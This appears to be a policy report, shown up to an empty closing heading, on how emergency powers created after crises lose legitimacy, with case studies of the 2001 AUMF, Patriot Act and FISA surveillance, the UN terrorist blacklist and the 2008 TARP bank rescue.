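# Emergency Powers Created After a Crisis: When They Lose Public Trust, and What That Means for AI

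## What emergency powers are and how they lose legitimacy

An emergency power is legal authority that lets officials act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows. Governments tend to create these powers within days or weeks of a crisis, when few people object, and critics often attack them years later as power grabs. Critics made that accusation about powers created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the bank failures of 2008, the euro crisis and Covid-19, and they now make it about the first emergency controls on artificial intelligence.

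The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force shows how far opinion of an emergency power can move. Congress passed it three days after the September 11 attacks, letting the president use force against anyone he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had harbored those who did. The Senate approved it unanimously and the House by 420 votes to 1, according to Congressional Digest's *Legislative Background on War Authority*. The law has no expiry date and is still in force. By 2021 presidents had relied on it for operations in at least 22 countries, according to Brown University researchers cited by Bomboy (2026) in *Looking Back*. *Congress Must Repeal the 2001 AUMF, Reassess Need for Global War*, a briefing by the campaign group Win Without War, calls it a "blank check" for endless war. In December 2025 a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced a bill to repeal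 it outright, but the bill has not become law.

### Three forms

Some emergency powers lapse unless somebody renews them. On the day Congress voted, President George W. Bush also declared a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act, a declaration ends after a year unless the president continues it, and every president since Bush has continued this one. Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, calls the latest explanation curt. The previous year's explanation, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), was no longer than that one and gave as its reason that "the terrorist threat continues". President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends it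 into a forty-eighth year, on the grounds that relations have not returned to normal and that work on agreements from January 1981 is unfinished.

Not all emergencies last this long. The one over Panama began in April 1988 and ended in April 1990, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that keeps a list of these declarations. But a yearly deadline is a weak check when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. A sunset clause avoids this by ending a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

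Some institutions founded in a crisis are permanent from the start. After the bank failures of 2008, for example, Congress set up new financial regulators with no end date. Since nobody promised that such bodies would go away, their critics ask who agreed to them and who can overrule them.

Governments can also stretch an old statute to a new use, as the United States has done with the 2001 authorization. According to FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, Congress meant it for al Qaeda and the Taliban, who harbored al Qaeda in Afghanistan, but successive administrations read it as covering "associated forces" as well. It has recently served as authority for strikes on ISIS in Nigeria. Stretching a statute is hard to oppose at the time because there is no vote on the new power. Executive branch lawyers adopt a reading, and the public may learn of it much later.

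### Two senses of legitimacy, and three sources

A power is legitimate in the descriptive sense if the people subject to it believe its holder has the right to use it. It is legitimate in the normative sense if the holder does have that right, whatever anyone believes. The two can differ, since a frightened public may accept a power that no official should have, and an angry public may reject one that is justified. The 420 to 1 vote for the 2001 authorization is decent evidence that legislators accepted it, but it is not evidence that they were right to do so.

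The usual account of where this belief comes from is based on research on the European Union. In 1999 the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' part in making the rules, from output legitimacy, which rests on how well the rules solve problems. He borrowed the terms from David Easton's 1965 work, which describes citizens' demands and support going into the political system and decisions coming out, but leaves what happens inside largely undescribed. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added "throughput", or procedure, meaning the quality of what happens between input and output. It covers whether officials answer for their decisions, whether citizens can get information, whether organized groups get a hearing, and whether the process is efficient.

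The legitimacy of an emergency power depends on who authorized it (input), how officials use it (procedure), and whether it works (output). The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force was about as strong on input as a law can be. It was weak on procedure, because presidents did not have to return to Congress for each new enemy. Its output is hard to judge, because there is no record of the attacks it may have prevented.

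Emergency powers fit this scheme awkwardly because they weaken procedure by definition, and often input too, in exchange for output. Officials ask to skip the usual steps because the danger is urgent. People may accept this as long as the danger is visible and the measures seem to work. Once either condition fails, the power has little other basis for legitimacy. If Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, is right that procedure is indispensable but cannot replace input or output, good procedure can only partly make up for this loss. An emergency agency that kept excellent records but produced no results would still struggle to keep its legitimacy.

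In her account, output legitimacy requires policies to be effective and to fit what citizens value. A rescue can therefore achieve its goals and still look illegitimate to people who think it saved the wrong party.

### Why trust rises and then falls

Political scientists call the jump in trust that often follows a sudden outside threat the "rally-round-the-flag effect." *From rally to reality* (Zoch and Wamsler, 2024) describes two mechanisms. People feel more loyal to their own group when they face a common adversary, and the national executive takes the lead in shaping opinion, which quiets its critics. Trust then typically declines as the consequences of the crisis become clearer (Boehm et al., 2023, *Public trust in the government*).

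American polls show this pattern. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) compiles surveys of how many people trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Pollsters' results can differ widely (in October 2008 one found 17 percent and another 31), so it is safest to follow a single pollster through each crisis. The first three rows below come from CBS News and the *New York Times*, and the last three from the Pew Research Center.

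| Percent who trust the government | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 | 31 | 38 | 26 |
| Late October 2001 | 55 | 70 | 47 |
| July 2002 | 38 | 45 | 34 |
| March 2019 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| April 2020 | 27 | 36 | 18 |
| August 2020 | 20 | 28 | 12 |

Trust rose by 24 points after September 11, then fell by 17 within nine months. In this series, most of the gain was gone before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, although Pew's timeline links the decline after 2001 to the Iraq War and the later financial crisis. Trust among Democrats rose by 21 points in 2001 but only 4 in 2020, although a Republican was president both times. A government that relies on a rally in trust to support its emergency measures may now get one only among its own supporters.

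Polls like these question different people each time, whereas Zoch and Wamsler used a German panel that asked about 6,500 adults the same questions before and during the pandemic. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.14 in the winter of 2020/21, about a third of a standard deviation. A year later it was 0.09 lower than before the pandemic, although trust in the federal government and parliament was still somewhat above its pre-pandemic level. Zoch and Wamsler attribute the later fall to stricter government measures, but their regressions support this only weakly. In the second year, no single restriction has a statistically significant link with trust. Adding all the restrictions to the model shrinks the unexplained fall from 0.09 to 0.05, but the standard error grows from 0.01 to 0.05, so the estimate has mostly become less precise.

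Legislators usually vote on an emergency power when trust in government is near its post-crisis peak, so a lopsided vote partly reflects its timing. Trust would probably have fallen afterwards anyway, so a fall after the power arrives doesn't show that the power caused it. Trust in government is also only a rough measure of legitimacy, since someone can think the president a fool and still accept his right to give the order. Zoch and Wamsler report that long economic crises, by contrast, frequently go with a lasting decline in trust, so a government that passes a bank rescue may never see an initial rise in trust.

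### When opposition becomes backlash

Most opposition to an emergency power is ordinary politics. From here on, "backlash" means opposition that seeks to abolish, leave or cripple an institution, not just to change one of its decisions.

The best-known academic account, *Conceptualising backlash politics* (Zürn and Alter, 2020), is more demanding. It gives backlash politics three necessary elements: the aim of returning to an earlier social condition, goals or tactics extraordinary enough to challenge the accepted ways of doing politics, and a place in mainstream public debate. Nostalgia, emotional appeals and the breaking of taboos often accompany these elements and make the results harder to predict. Speyer, in *Backlash*, objects that this is hard to distinguish from what scholars already call norm contestation. She would reserve the word for resistance within a group to its own institutions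 and their fundamental norms.

*Backlash against International Courts* (Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, 2018) draws a simpler distinction between pushback, which tries to steer a court's future rulings, and backlash, which leads to major reform of the court or to its end. Its example of pushback is the 2012 Brighton Declaration, in which European governments sought to shift the balance on human rights from the European Court of Human Rights towards national institutions. The tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, by contrast, ruled on land rights in Zimbabwe, became a political target and was eventually suspended. Madsen and colleagues also warn against studying only the campaigns that succeed. Yet their own definition of backlash relies on results, which is a reason to define it by what the opponents want instead. Their companion article on five case studies, *Special Issue*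 (2018), found that attempts to diminish or destroy a court's authority were very rare and that pushback was widespread. They suggest that pushback is so frequent partly because many of these legal systems lack adequate channels for disagreement.

This account of backlash needs one adjustment for emergency powers. A campaign to let a temporary power lapse aims to return to how things were, but the people who made the power temporary intended that too, so it would be odd to call the campaign backlash. The bill to repeal the 2001 authorization is also ordinary opposition, because its sponsors want to end a power through the same congressional process that created it. A campaign to close a regulator or pull a country out of an international body could count as backlash.

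### Higgs and Schmitt

Many of these attacks reflect a general suspicion that emergency government never quite ends. The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the standard version of this argument in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American government grew rapidly during the two world wars and the Great Depression, and that much of this growth, but never all of it, was later reversed. The claim that powers expand in a crisis and do not fully shrink back is called the ratchet effect. *Government Growth*, an encyclopedia entry on Econlib, a site with free-market sympathies, gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. A later Econlib article finds the same effect in surveillance after 2001 and bank regulation after 2008. The claim is about the overall level of government, so the end of the Panama emergency does not refute it.

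The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, had a more radical view. He wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* summarizes his argument. General rules do not settle their own application, so somebody has to decide how they apply to a particular case. The rules do not determine who that is, so there must be an authority prior to the law. If he is right, legal limits on emergency powers hold only as long as the sovereign lets them. The argument is weak where it moves from "somebody must decide" to "one authority decides, above the law", because a constitution can divide the decision so that one body declares the emergency, another renews it and a third reviews what officials do under it. A follower of Schmitt would reply that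 the division lasts only until someone strong enough ignores it, and no legal text can rule that out.

### Three charges inside one phrase

"Power grab" can mean that the power is unlawful, that officials abuse it, or that they sought it for its own sake. People who use the phrase seldom say which, and each claim requires different evidence.

Courts decide whether an official act or power is lawful through judicial review. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), as Bomboy recounts, the Supreme Court held by 5 to 3 that the 2001 authorization did not entitle the president to set up the military commission that had tried Osama bin Laden's driver. The court ruled against the president even though the country had been under a declared emergency for almost five years.

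Officials can abuse a lawful power by using it on the wrong people, for the wrong purpose, or for longer than the danger requires. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, decided two years before *Hamdan*, the Court considered the case of an American citizen captured in Afghanistan and held by the military as an enemy combatant. The plurality accepted that Congress had authorized his detention. But it also concluded that he must have a chance to contest the grounds for it before a neutral decision-maker, and that the authorization did not cover indefinite detention for interrogation.

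The charge that officials wanted the power all along is about motive, and it is the hardest to prove. The survival of a "temporary" power for decades, which critics often cite, isn't enough. A 2006 Econlib post, itself on the critics' side, says that keeping a temporary measure may simply be the path of least resistance, and that showing officials foresaw the ratchet and exploited it would take further evidence. Such evidence could include a draft law that predates the crisis or a refusal to accept limits that had no downside. Zhang, writing for the left-wing outlet Truthout, argues that the orders of 2001 laid the groundwork for a "power grab" by President Trump a generation later. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the officials of 2001 wanted that outcome.

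A government that wins in court has answered only the charge that it acted unlawfully, and it may keep losing the argument over the other two charges.

The rest of this report covers four things about each case: what triggered the power, what checks came with it, whom it harmed, and what became of it. Comparisons across countries and the dispute over how to limit such powers come after the cases. Whom a power harmed is the easiest of the four to overlook. Under the 2001 authorization, much of the harm fell on detainees at Guantánamo Bay and on people in countries where American forces struck, hardly any of whom could vote in an American election. That may partly explain why a law with so many critics has outlasted four presidencies.

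## Surveillance and blacklisting after 9/11

Six weeks after authorizing the use of force abroad, Congress gave domestic investigators many new powers through the USA PATRIOT Act (the Patriot Act). The House passed it 357 to 66 on October 24, 2001, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1 the next day. President Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. Earlier that month, the House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a more cautious bill, but House leaders replaced it with one closer to what the administration wanted, and few members had time to read the new version before voting.

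Much of the Patriot Act loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Congress passed FISA after a Senate inquiry found that the executive branch had long spied on people for their political views, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). FISA created a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and required the government to show it probable cause that each target was a foreign power or an agent of one. Before 2001, foreign intelligence had to be the purpose of this surveillance. The Patriot Act required only that it be "a significant purpose", so the government could use FISA in cases that were largely criminal. The Patriot Act also allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a person from phone to phone, and widened the FBI's power to issue national security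 letters, which demand phone and bank records without a judge's approval.

Officials had asked for some of these powers before. The Clinton administration requested easier roving wiretaps after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and Congress refused. This history gives some support to critics who think officials wanted the powers all along, but investigators may ask twice for the same tool simply because they think they need it.

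Sixteen of the surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, including the "significant purpose" rule, roving wiretaps and Section 215, which covered business records. When they came up for renewal, Congress made 14 permanent and kept an end date only for roving wiretaps and Section 215. The power to issue national security letters had no expiry date. The Justice Department's inspector general later counted about 8,500 requests made through these letters in 2000 and more than 143,000 from 2003 to 2005, and he found serious misuse.

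### Section 215 and the phone records

Before the Patriot Act, the FBI could ask the surveillance court for records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. It had to present specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the act let the FBI demand "any tangible things" from anyone, for an investigation to protect against international terrorism or spying. Librarians protested because the words clearly covered borrowing records. When Congress renewed the section in March 2006, it added what looked like a limit by requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

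Less than three months later, that limit became the legal basis for collecting phone records in bulk. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had been gathering Americans' call records since 2001 on the president's authority alone, and the administration wanted firmer legal support. Its lawyers told the surveillance court that all the records were relevant because analysts could not find a terrorist's unknown contacts without searching the full set. The court agreed in May 2006 but did not write an opinion explaining why until August 2013.

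Phone companies sent the NSA daily lists of who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what was said on the calls. The agency kept the records for five years. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number has 75 new contacts, one search takes in about 420,000 numbers (75 × 75 × 75).

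Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011 while this reading was still secret. Members could in principle see a classified summary, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules kept him from explaining. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

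That June, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents. The first one the *Guardian* published was a court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records. Jim Sensenbrenner, the Republican who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said Congress had never meant to allow this.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, examined the program with access to classified files. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The closest case was that of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the program. Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215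 did not authorize the program. The two who disagreed argued that call records can also quickly show that a foreign plot has no link to the United States. That benefit is real but modest for a database of this size.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the program had been unlawful all along, because everyone's records could not be "relevant" in any ordinary sense of the word. The court rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the section, saying Congress could not have approved a program that many of its members and the public did not know about.

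Section 215 expired a few weeks later, on June 1, and Congress revived it in narrower form the next day with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies now kept the records, and the government had to name a specific person, account or device to get them. The act also required the government to publish the surveillance court's significant rulings, or at least summaries of them. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records collected under the narrower program because companies had sent data it had no right to hold, and it shut the program down soon afterwards. The oversight board reported in 2020 that the program had cost $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

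Section 215 lapsed on March 15, 2020, and was never renewed. Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal by May, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders dropped the vote. The older, narrower rules returned for new investigations. Hardly anybody noticed in the first months of the pandemic. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* suggests that the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance powers were part of mainstream national discussion.

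### How Section 702 reaches Americans

Section 702 of FISA also began as a secret program. Soon after September 11, the Bush administration started intercepting communications between suspected terrorists and people in other countries. It bypassed FISA because it considered the law's procedures too burdensome. After the press exposed the program in 2005, the administration went to the surveillance court, which approved a broad version in January 2007 but insisted that May on approving each target itself. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed a temporary law that August and Section 702 in July 2008.

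Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States from American phone and internet companies. Once a year, the FISA court reviews a certification that sets out the categories of intelligence sought and the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. The agencies then pick the targets without the court's approval of each one, and order companies to help. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the community-run site anoni.net, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

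The government is not allowed to target Americans, but it collects the emails they send to targets. Officials call this incidental collection. Nobody has published a count of the Americans affected. The messages go into databases that the FBI can search for a particular American's name, number or address without a warrant, and most of the dispute is about these searches.

The FBI has often broken its own rules for these searches. A court ruling that the government released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. According to the Brennan Center, the people searched for included 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, protesters across the political spectrum, journalists and members of Congress. This is abuse of a lawful power, one of the charges distinguished in section 1, and the evidence for it comes from the government's own audits.

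Searches have since become much rarer. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, counts 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The official statistical report calls the latest change a slight increase, though it is a rise of 34 percent. More than half of the fall since 2022 came before Congress tightened the law in April 2024, so the FBI's internal reforms probably explain much of it. However, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches and that the real number may be much higher (Goitein, 2026).

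### The case for the program, and the tied vote

Defenders of Section 702 have better evidence than defenders of the phone records program had. The same oversight board that found so little use for Section 215 reported in 2014 that Section 702 had helped uncover plots, and that in about 30 cases it had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots. The board's criticism of the other program makes its praise here somewhat more credible. More recent claims are harder to check. Members of the intelligence committees say that about 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the program, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that losing it would "significantly impair U.S. security", in a collection of endorsements from the office of the Senate Republican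 Leader (2026). The 60 percent figure measures how much officials use the material, and outsiders can't tell from it what officials would have missed without the program. It also covers the whole program, while most critics want to change only the searches for Americans.

On those searches, CSIS's *Section 702* argues that the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The surveillance court has taken this view four times, by CSIS's count. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, also raised a practical objection, that agents usually run these searches early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause. Critics answer that the government could collect the messages without a warrant only because the target was a foreigner, so using them to investigate an American gets around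 the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A federal district court in New York accepted a version of this argument in *Hasbajrami* in February 2025. It was the first court to require a warrant, and in March 2026 the ruling was on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The tax analogy seems weak to me as a matter of policy, whatever its force in law, because people know they are sending the tax authority their returns.

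In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Most Republicans voted for it, and most Democrats voted against it while a Democrat was president. Congress then renewed Section 702 for two years with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer and a written factual reason before searching for an American. Searches for politicians or journalists need the deputy director's approval. With narrow exceptions, the FBI may not search solely to find evidence of an ordinary crime. These limits are serious, but nearly all rely on the FBI to supervise itself.

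The same law, passed 23 years after 9/11 as a reform meant to restrain the power, also enlarged it. It added drug trafficking to the subjects of foreign intelligence and extended the duty to assist to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

### The lapse of June 2026

The two-year renewal expired in April 2026. The House passed a three-year extension, the Senate blocked it, and Congress passed two short extensions instead. Wyden allowed the second on the condition that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee ask the government to declassify a March 17 surveillance court ruling, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The watchdog group POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* says the ruling reportedly describes new improper searches by the FBI, the CIA and the NSA. The government missed the senators' 15-day deadline, so Congress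 was again debating a surveillance law without a public account of how officials had used it.

Even so, negotiators had a bipartisan compromise to renew the power for three more years. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had accused several of the president's opponents of mortgage fraud, and Democrats refused to renew the power with him in charge of the spy agencies. On June 11 the House rejected an extension of just three weeks by 218 votes to 198, as CBS News' *House rejects last-minute extension for key FISA spy power* reported. The bill needed two-thirds under a fast-track procedure. According to the advocacy group Free Press's *House Blocks Extension of Section 702 Spying Powers* (2026), 199 Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against it. Two years earlier, under President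 Biden, 147 House Democrats had voted to renew largely the same program.

Section 702 expired at the end of June 12, for the first time since 2008, but collection continued. Under the 2008 law, any order in force when the section expires stays in force until its own end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Companies must still comply with these orders and remain protected from lawsuits. In a 2008 precedent, the surveillance court ordered Yahoo to cooperate after the stopgap law had expired. The court reportedly approved a new one-year certification this March, so the program can run until March 17, 2027. After that date, the government would generally have to seek a separate court order for each target and show probable cause.

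Supporters had warned of disaster, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a serious calamity on our shores", but the House then left for a recess of more than a week. The grace period sensibly spares the agencies a sudden stop, but it also lets the government keep the program running for almost a year after a deadline by getting a fresh certification shortly before it. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained in 2024 that this used a secret court to get around Congress. In June 2026 Cotton and Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to draft a lawful executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. Even a lawful order would move the program back towards presidential authority, under which it began in 2001.

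The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and supporters of the program hurried to renew it before then. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had joined his party's leaders in June in refusing renewal without significant reforms, but he now urged Congress to act before the new members arrived because they would produce "a very different 702", as Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept on November 20, reported that Himes and Mark Warner, his counterpart in the Senate, were pressing for renewal while Wyden insisted on major reforms. One Republican senator proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes.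 More than 25 civil society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote. Senate leaders had hoped to package the renewal with a spending bill, but the bill House Republicans published on December 8 left it out, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*.

Himes may be right that the program saves lives, but the plan to vote before newly elected representatives take office gives up input legitimacy to get a result. Such haste invites accusations of a power grab.

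### What the sunset clauses did

For most of this period, the sunset clauses did not end any surveillance powers. Congress renewed Section 215 repeatedly between 2006 and 2015, and Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But the deadlines did force a debate, and nearly every limit on Section 702 came in a renewal bill. The deadlines even helped with national security letters, which had no sunset clause. The March 2006 law that renewed the expiring provisions also let recipients challenge the letters in court and ordered the inspector general's audit.

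In 2010 and 2011, most members of Congress were debating a text without access to the secret interpretation that determined how it was being applied, and the deadline achieved nothing until Snowden revealed that interpretation. Both powers eventually lapsed because disputes involving President Trump blocked renewals that had majority support. The dispute in 2020 was over his threatened veto, and the one in 2026 was over his choice of intelligence chief. The lapses can be seen as accidents, but the 2026 lapse can also be seen as a sunset clause working as it should, because it let legislators withhold a power from people they did not trust with it. The later discussion of design considers how far such clauses can be relied on in general.

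### The UN blacklist

The United Nations Security Council created its terrorist blacklist in 1999 to put pressure on the Taliban, and soon added Osama bin Laden and his associates. The list grew quickly after September 11, and in January 2002 the Council extended it to al-Qaeda's associates anywhere in the world. It had no sunset clause, and no legislature could let it lapse. Any government could propose a name, and if none of the Council's 15 members objected, every country had to freeze that person's assets and bar them from travel. The people listed got no hearing and often no reasons, and they could not appeal to any court or independent body.

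Mistaken listings were hard to undo. In November 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin for their links to al-Barakaat, a network Somalis abroad used to send money home. Two of them waited nine months to get off the list, and the third waited almost five years. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks, later reported that the FBI could not substantiate a link between al-Barakaat and terrorism.

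The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on the list in October 2001. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN's decision, and he sued. A lower EU court dismissed the case in 2005, holding that it had almost no power to question the Security Council. The European Court of Justice overruled it in September 2008. The court said that it was reviewing the EU's regulation, not the UN's resolution, and that the EU had to respect basic rights no matter who had asked for the freeze. It found that the EU had violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property, and gave the EU three months to fix the violations. The EU sent him a short summary of reasons and kept the freeze. He sued again, and in July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that there was not enough evidence for any of the allegations against him.

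The first judgment meant that European governments might break their duties to the UN by obeying their own courts. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, talks to the person listed and recommends whether to keep the name. At first the committee could ignore the recommendation, and a single government could keep a person on the list. Since June 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all 15 members vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after the ombudsperson had reviewed his case.

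The ombudsperson's office still falls short of a court, because governments decide how much secret evidence to show the ombudsperson, and petitioners may never see it. But most of the cases decided in the office's first decade ended in removal from the list, which suggests that the review was real and that the list had held many people who did not belong on it. The office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, so people on the Council's other sanctions lists have no ombudsperson.

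## The American bank rescue of 2008 and the agencies that followed

Americans watched the bank rescue of 2008 as it happened, whereas they learned of the phone records program seven years after a court first approved it. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. The next day the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG). That Saturday, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgages and securities based on them from financial firms.

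His proposal was two and a half pages long and asked for about 5 percent of the country's annual output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab*. It would have let the secretary take any action he considered necessary "without limitation" and ignore the usual law on public contracts, as The Washington Times (2008) reported. Under Section 8, his decisions could "not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency."

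Critics called the Treasury's bailout plan a power grab within days, before anyone had used the power. *Why You Should Hate the Treasury Bailout Proposal* (2008), on the financial blog Naked Capitalism, called the plan a "financial coup d'etat". The Nation's *Is Paulson's Bailout Proposal Constitutional?* used the words "power grab" twice. Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times* called the plan the financial equivalent of the Patriot Act, according to Democracy Now!'s *Legality of $700 Billion Bailout Questioned* (2008).

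There was a case for Section 8's blanket ban on court review, since a lawsuit during the panic could have frozen the purchases. The ABA Journal's *Bush Bailout Plan Would Protect Treasury Secretary from Lawsuits* reports that Barney Frank, the Democrat who led the House Financial Services Committee, also left court review out of his draft. Christopher Dodd, his counterpart in the Senate, wanted courts to be able to set aside arbitrary decisions. Dodd's version prevailed and the rescue still went ahead, so the ban had gained Paulson little and had aroused suspicion.

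### The law that passed

On September 29 the House rejected a negotiated bill 228 to 205, with two-thirds of Republicans against it. The Dow Jones stock index fell 778 points that day, about 7 percent. The Senate added tax breaks and a higher limit on federal deposit insurance and passed the bill 74 to 25. On October 3 the House approved it 263 to 171, and President Bush signed it the same day. Both candidates in that autumn's presidential election, Barack Obama and John McCain, voted for it in the Senate, so voters who hated the rescue had no major-party candidate who had opposed it.

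The law created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and put several checks on it:

- The Treasury got the money in stages, and Congress could vote to block the last $350 billion.
- A special inspector general investigated fraud, and his office's work led to hundreds of criminal convictions.
- A Congressional Oversight Panel, led by the Harvard law professor Elizabeth Warren, published regular reports on how the Treasury used the money.
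- Courts could overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, although the law limited their power to halt a transaction.
- The power to make new commitments ended on December 31, 2009, unless the secretary extended it, and he could extend it only to October 3, 2010.

The checks did little to limit what the Treasury could buy. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *An Initial Review of the Bailout Agreement* complained that the negotiated text had not narrowed the secretary's discretion at all. It had a point, because the law defined "troubled assets" to include mortgages and any other financial instrument that the secretary, after consulting the Fed's chairman, thought he needed to buy. Less than two weeks after the vote, Paulson announced that he would put $250 billion into bank shares instead of mortgages. In December a bill to help carmakers failed in the Senate, and the Bush administration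 lent them TARP money anyway. The administration was stretching a statute in the way section 1 describes, though this one was only eleven weeks old.

The expiry date, on the other hand, worked. Paulson's successor, Timothy Geithner, used his one extension, and Congress let the power to make new commitments end on October 3, 2010. The Dodd-Frank financial reform law had also cut the program's ceiling to $475 billion that July, according to *Lifetime Cost* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

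### What TARP cost, and what people thought it cost

In its final report on the program, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) put TARP's lifetime cost at $31 billion. The Treasury paid out $444 billion, and firms repaid most of it, with interest and dividends.

| Billions of dollars | Paid out | Final cost or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 246 | gain of 24 |
| AIG | 68 | cost of 15 |
| Carmakers | 80 | cost of 12 |
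| Programs to restart lending markets | 19 | gain of 3 |
| Help for homeowners | 31 | cost of 31 |
| Total | 444 | cost of 31 |

Even the $15 billion loss on AIG depends partly on what the government counts. The government also received AIG shares in return for the Fed's loan, but the official TARP tables leave out the $17.55 billion it made on them, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Analytical Perspectives*. Counting that money would turn the loss on AIG into a small gain and cut the cost of the whole program to about $14 billion.

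In a Bloomberg poll of likely voters in October 2010, 60 percent said most of the TARP money lent to banks was lost, and 33 percent said the government would recover most of it. In a Pew survey a month later, only 16 percent knew that banks had already repaid more than half their loans. In July 2010, Pew had found that 47 percent thought TARP became law under Obama, and only 34 percent correctly named Bush.

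Voters had some excuse, because the official cost estimate kept changing. The budget office's post *The Troubled Asset Relief Program* gave an expected cost of $109 billion early in 2010. HousingWire's *CBO drops estimate TARP cost 19 billion* reported that the estimate was $66 billion in August 2010, $25 billion that November and $19 billion the following spring. But none of these estimates came close to a loss of most of the money.

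A better defense of the skeptics is that the terms could have been a gift to the banks even though the banks paid the money back. In 2008 taxpayers took on risks that private investors refused at any similar price. Warren's panel estimated in February 2009 that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets then worth about $176 billion. Deborah Lucas, an economist at MIT, estimated in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019) that all the crisis rescues together cost roughly $500 billion when such risks are counted. Most of that was for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the government rescued outside TARP. The budget office concedes part of the point, since it describes the final cost as near the low end of what people expected at the start.

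### Where the anger went

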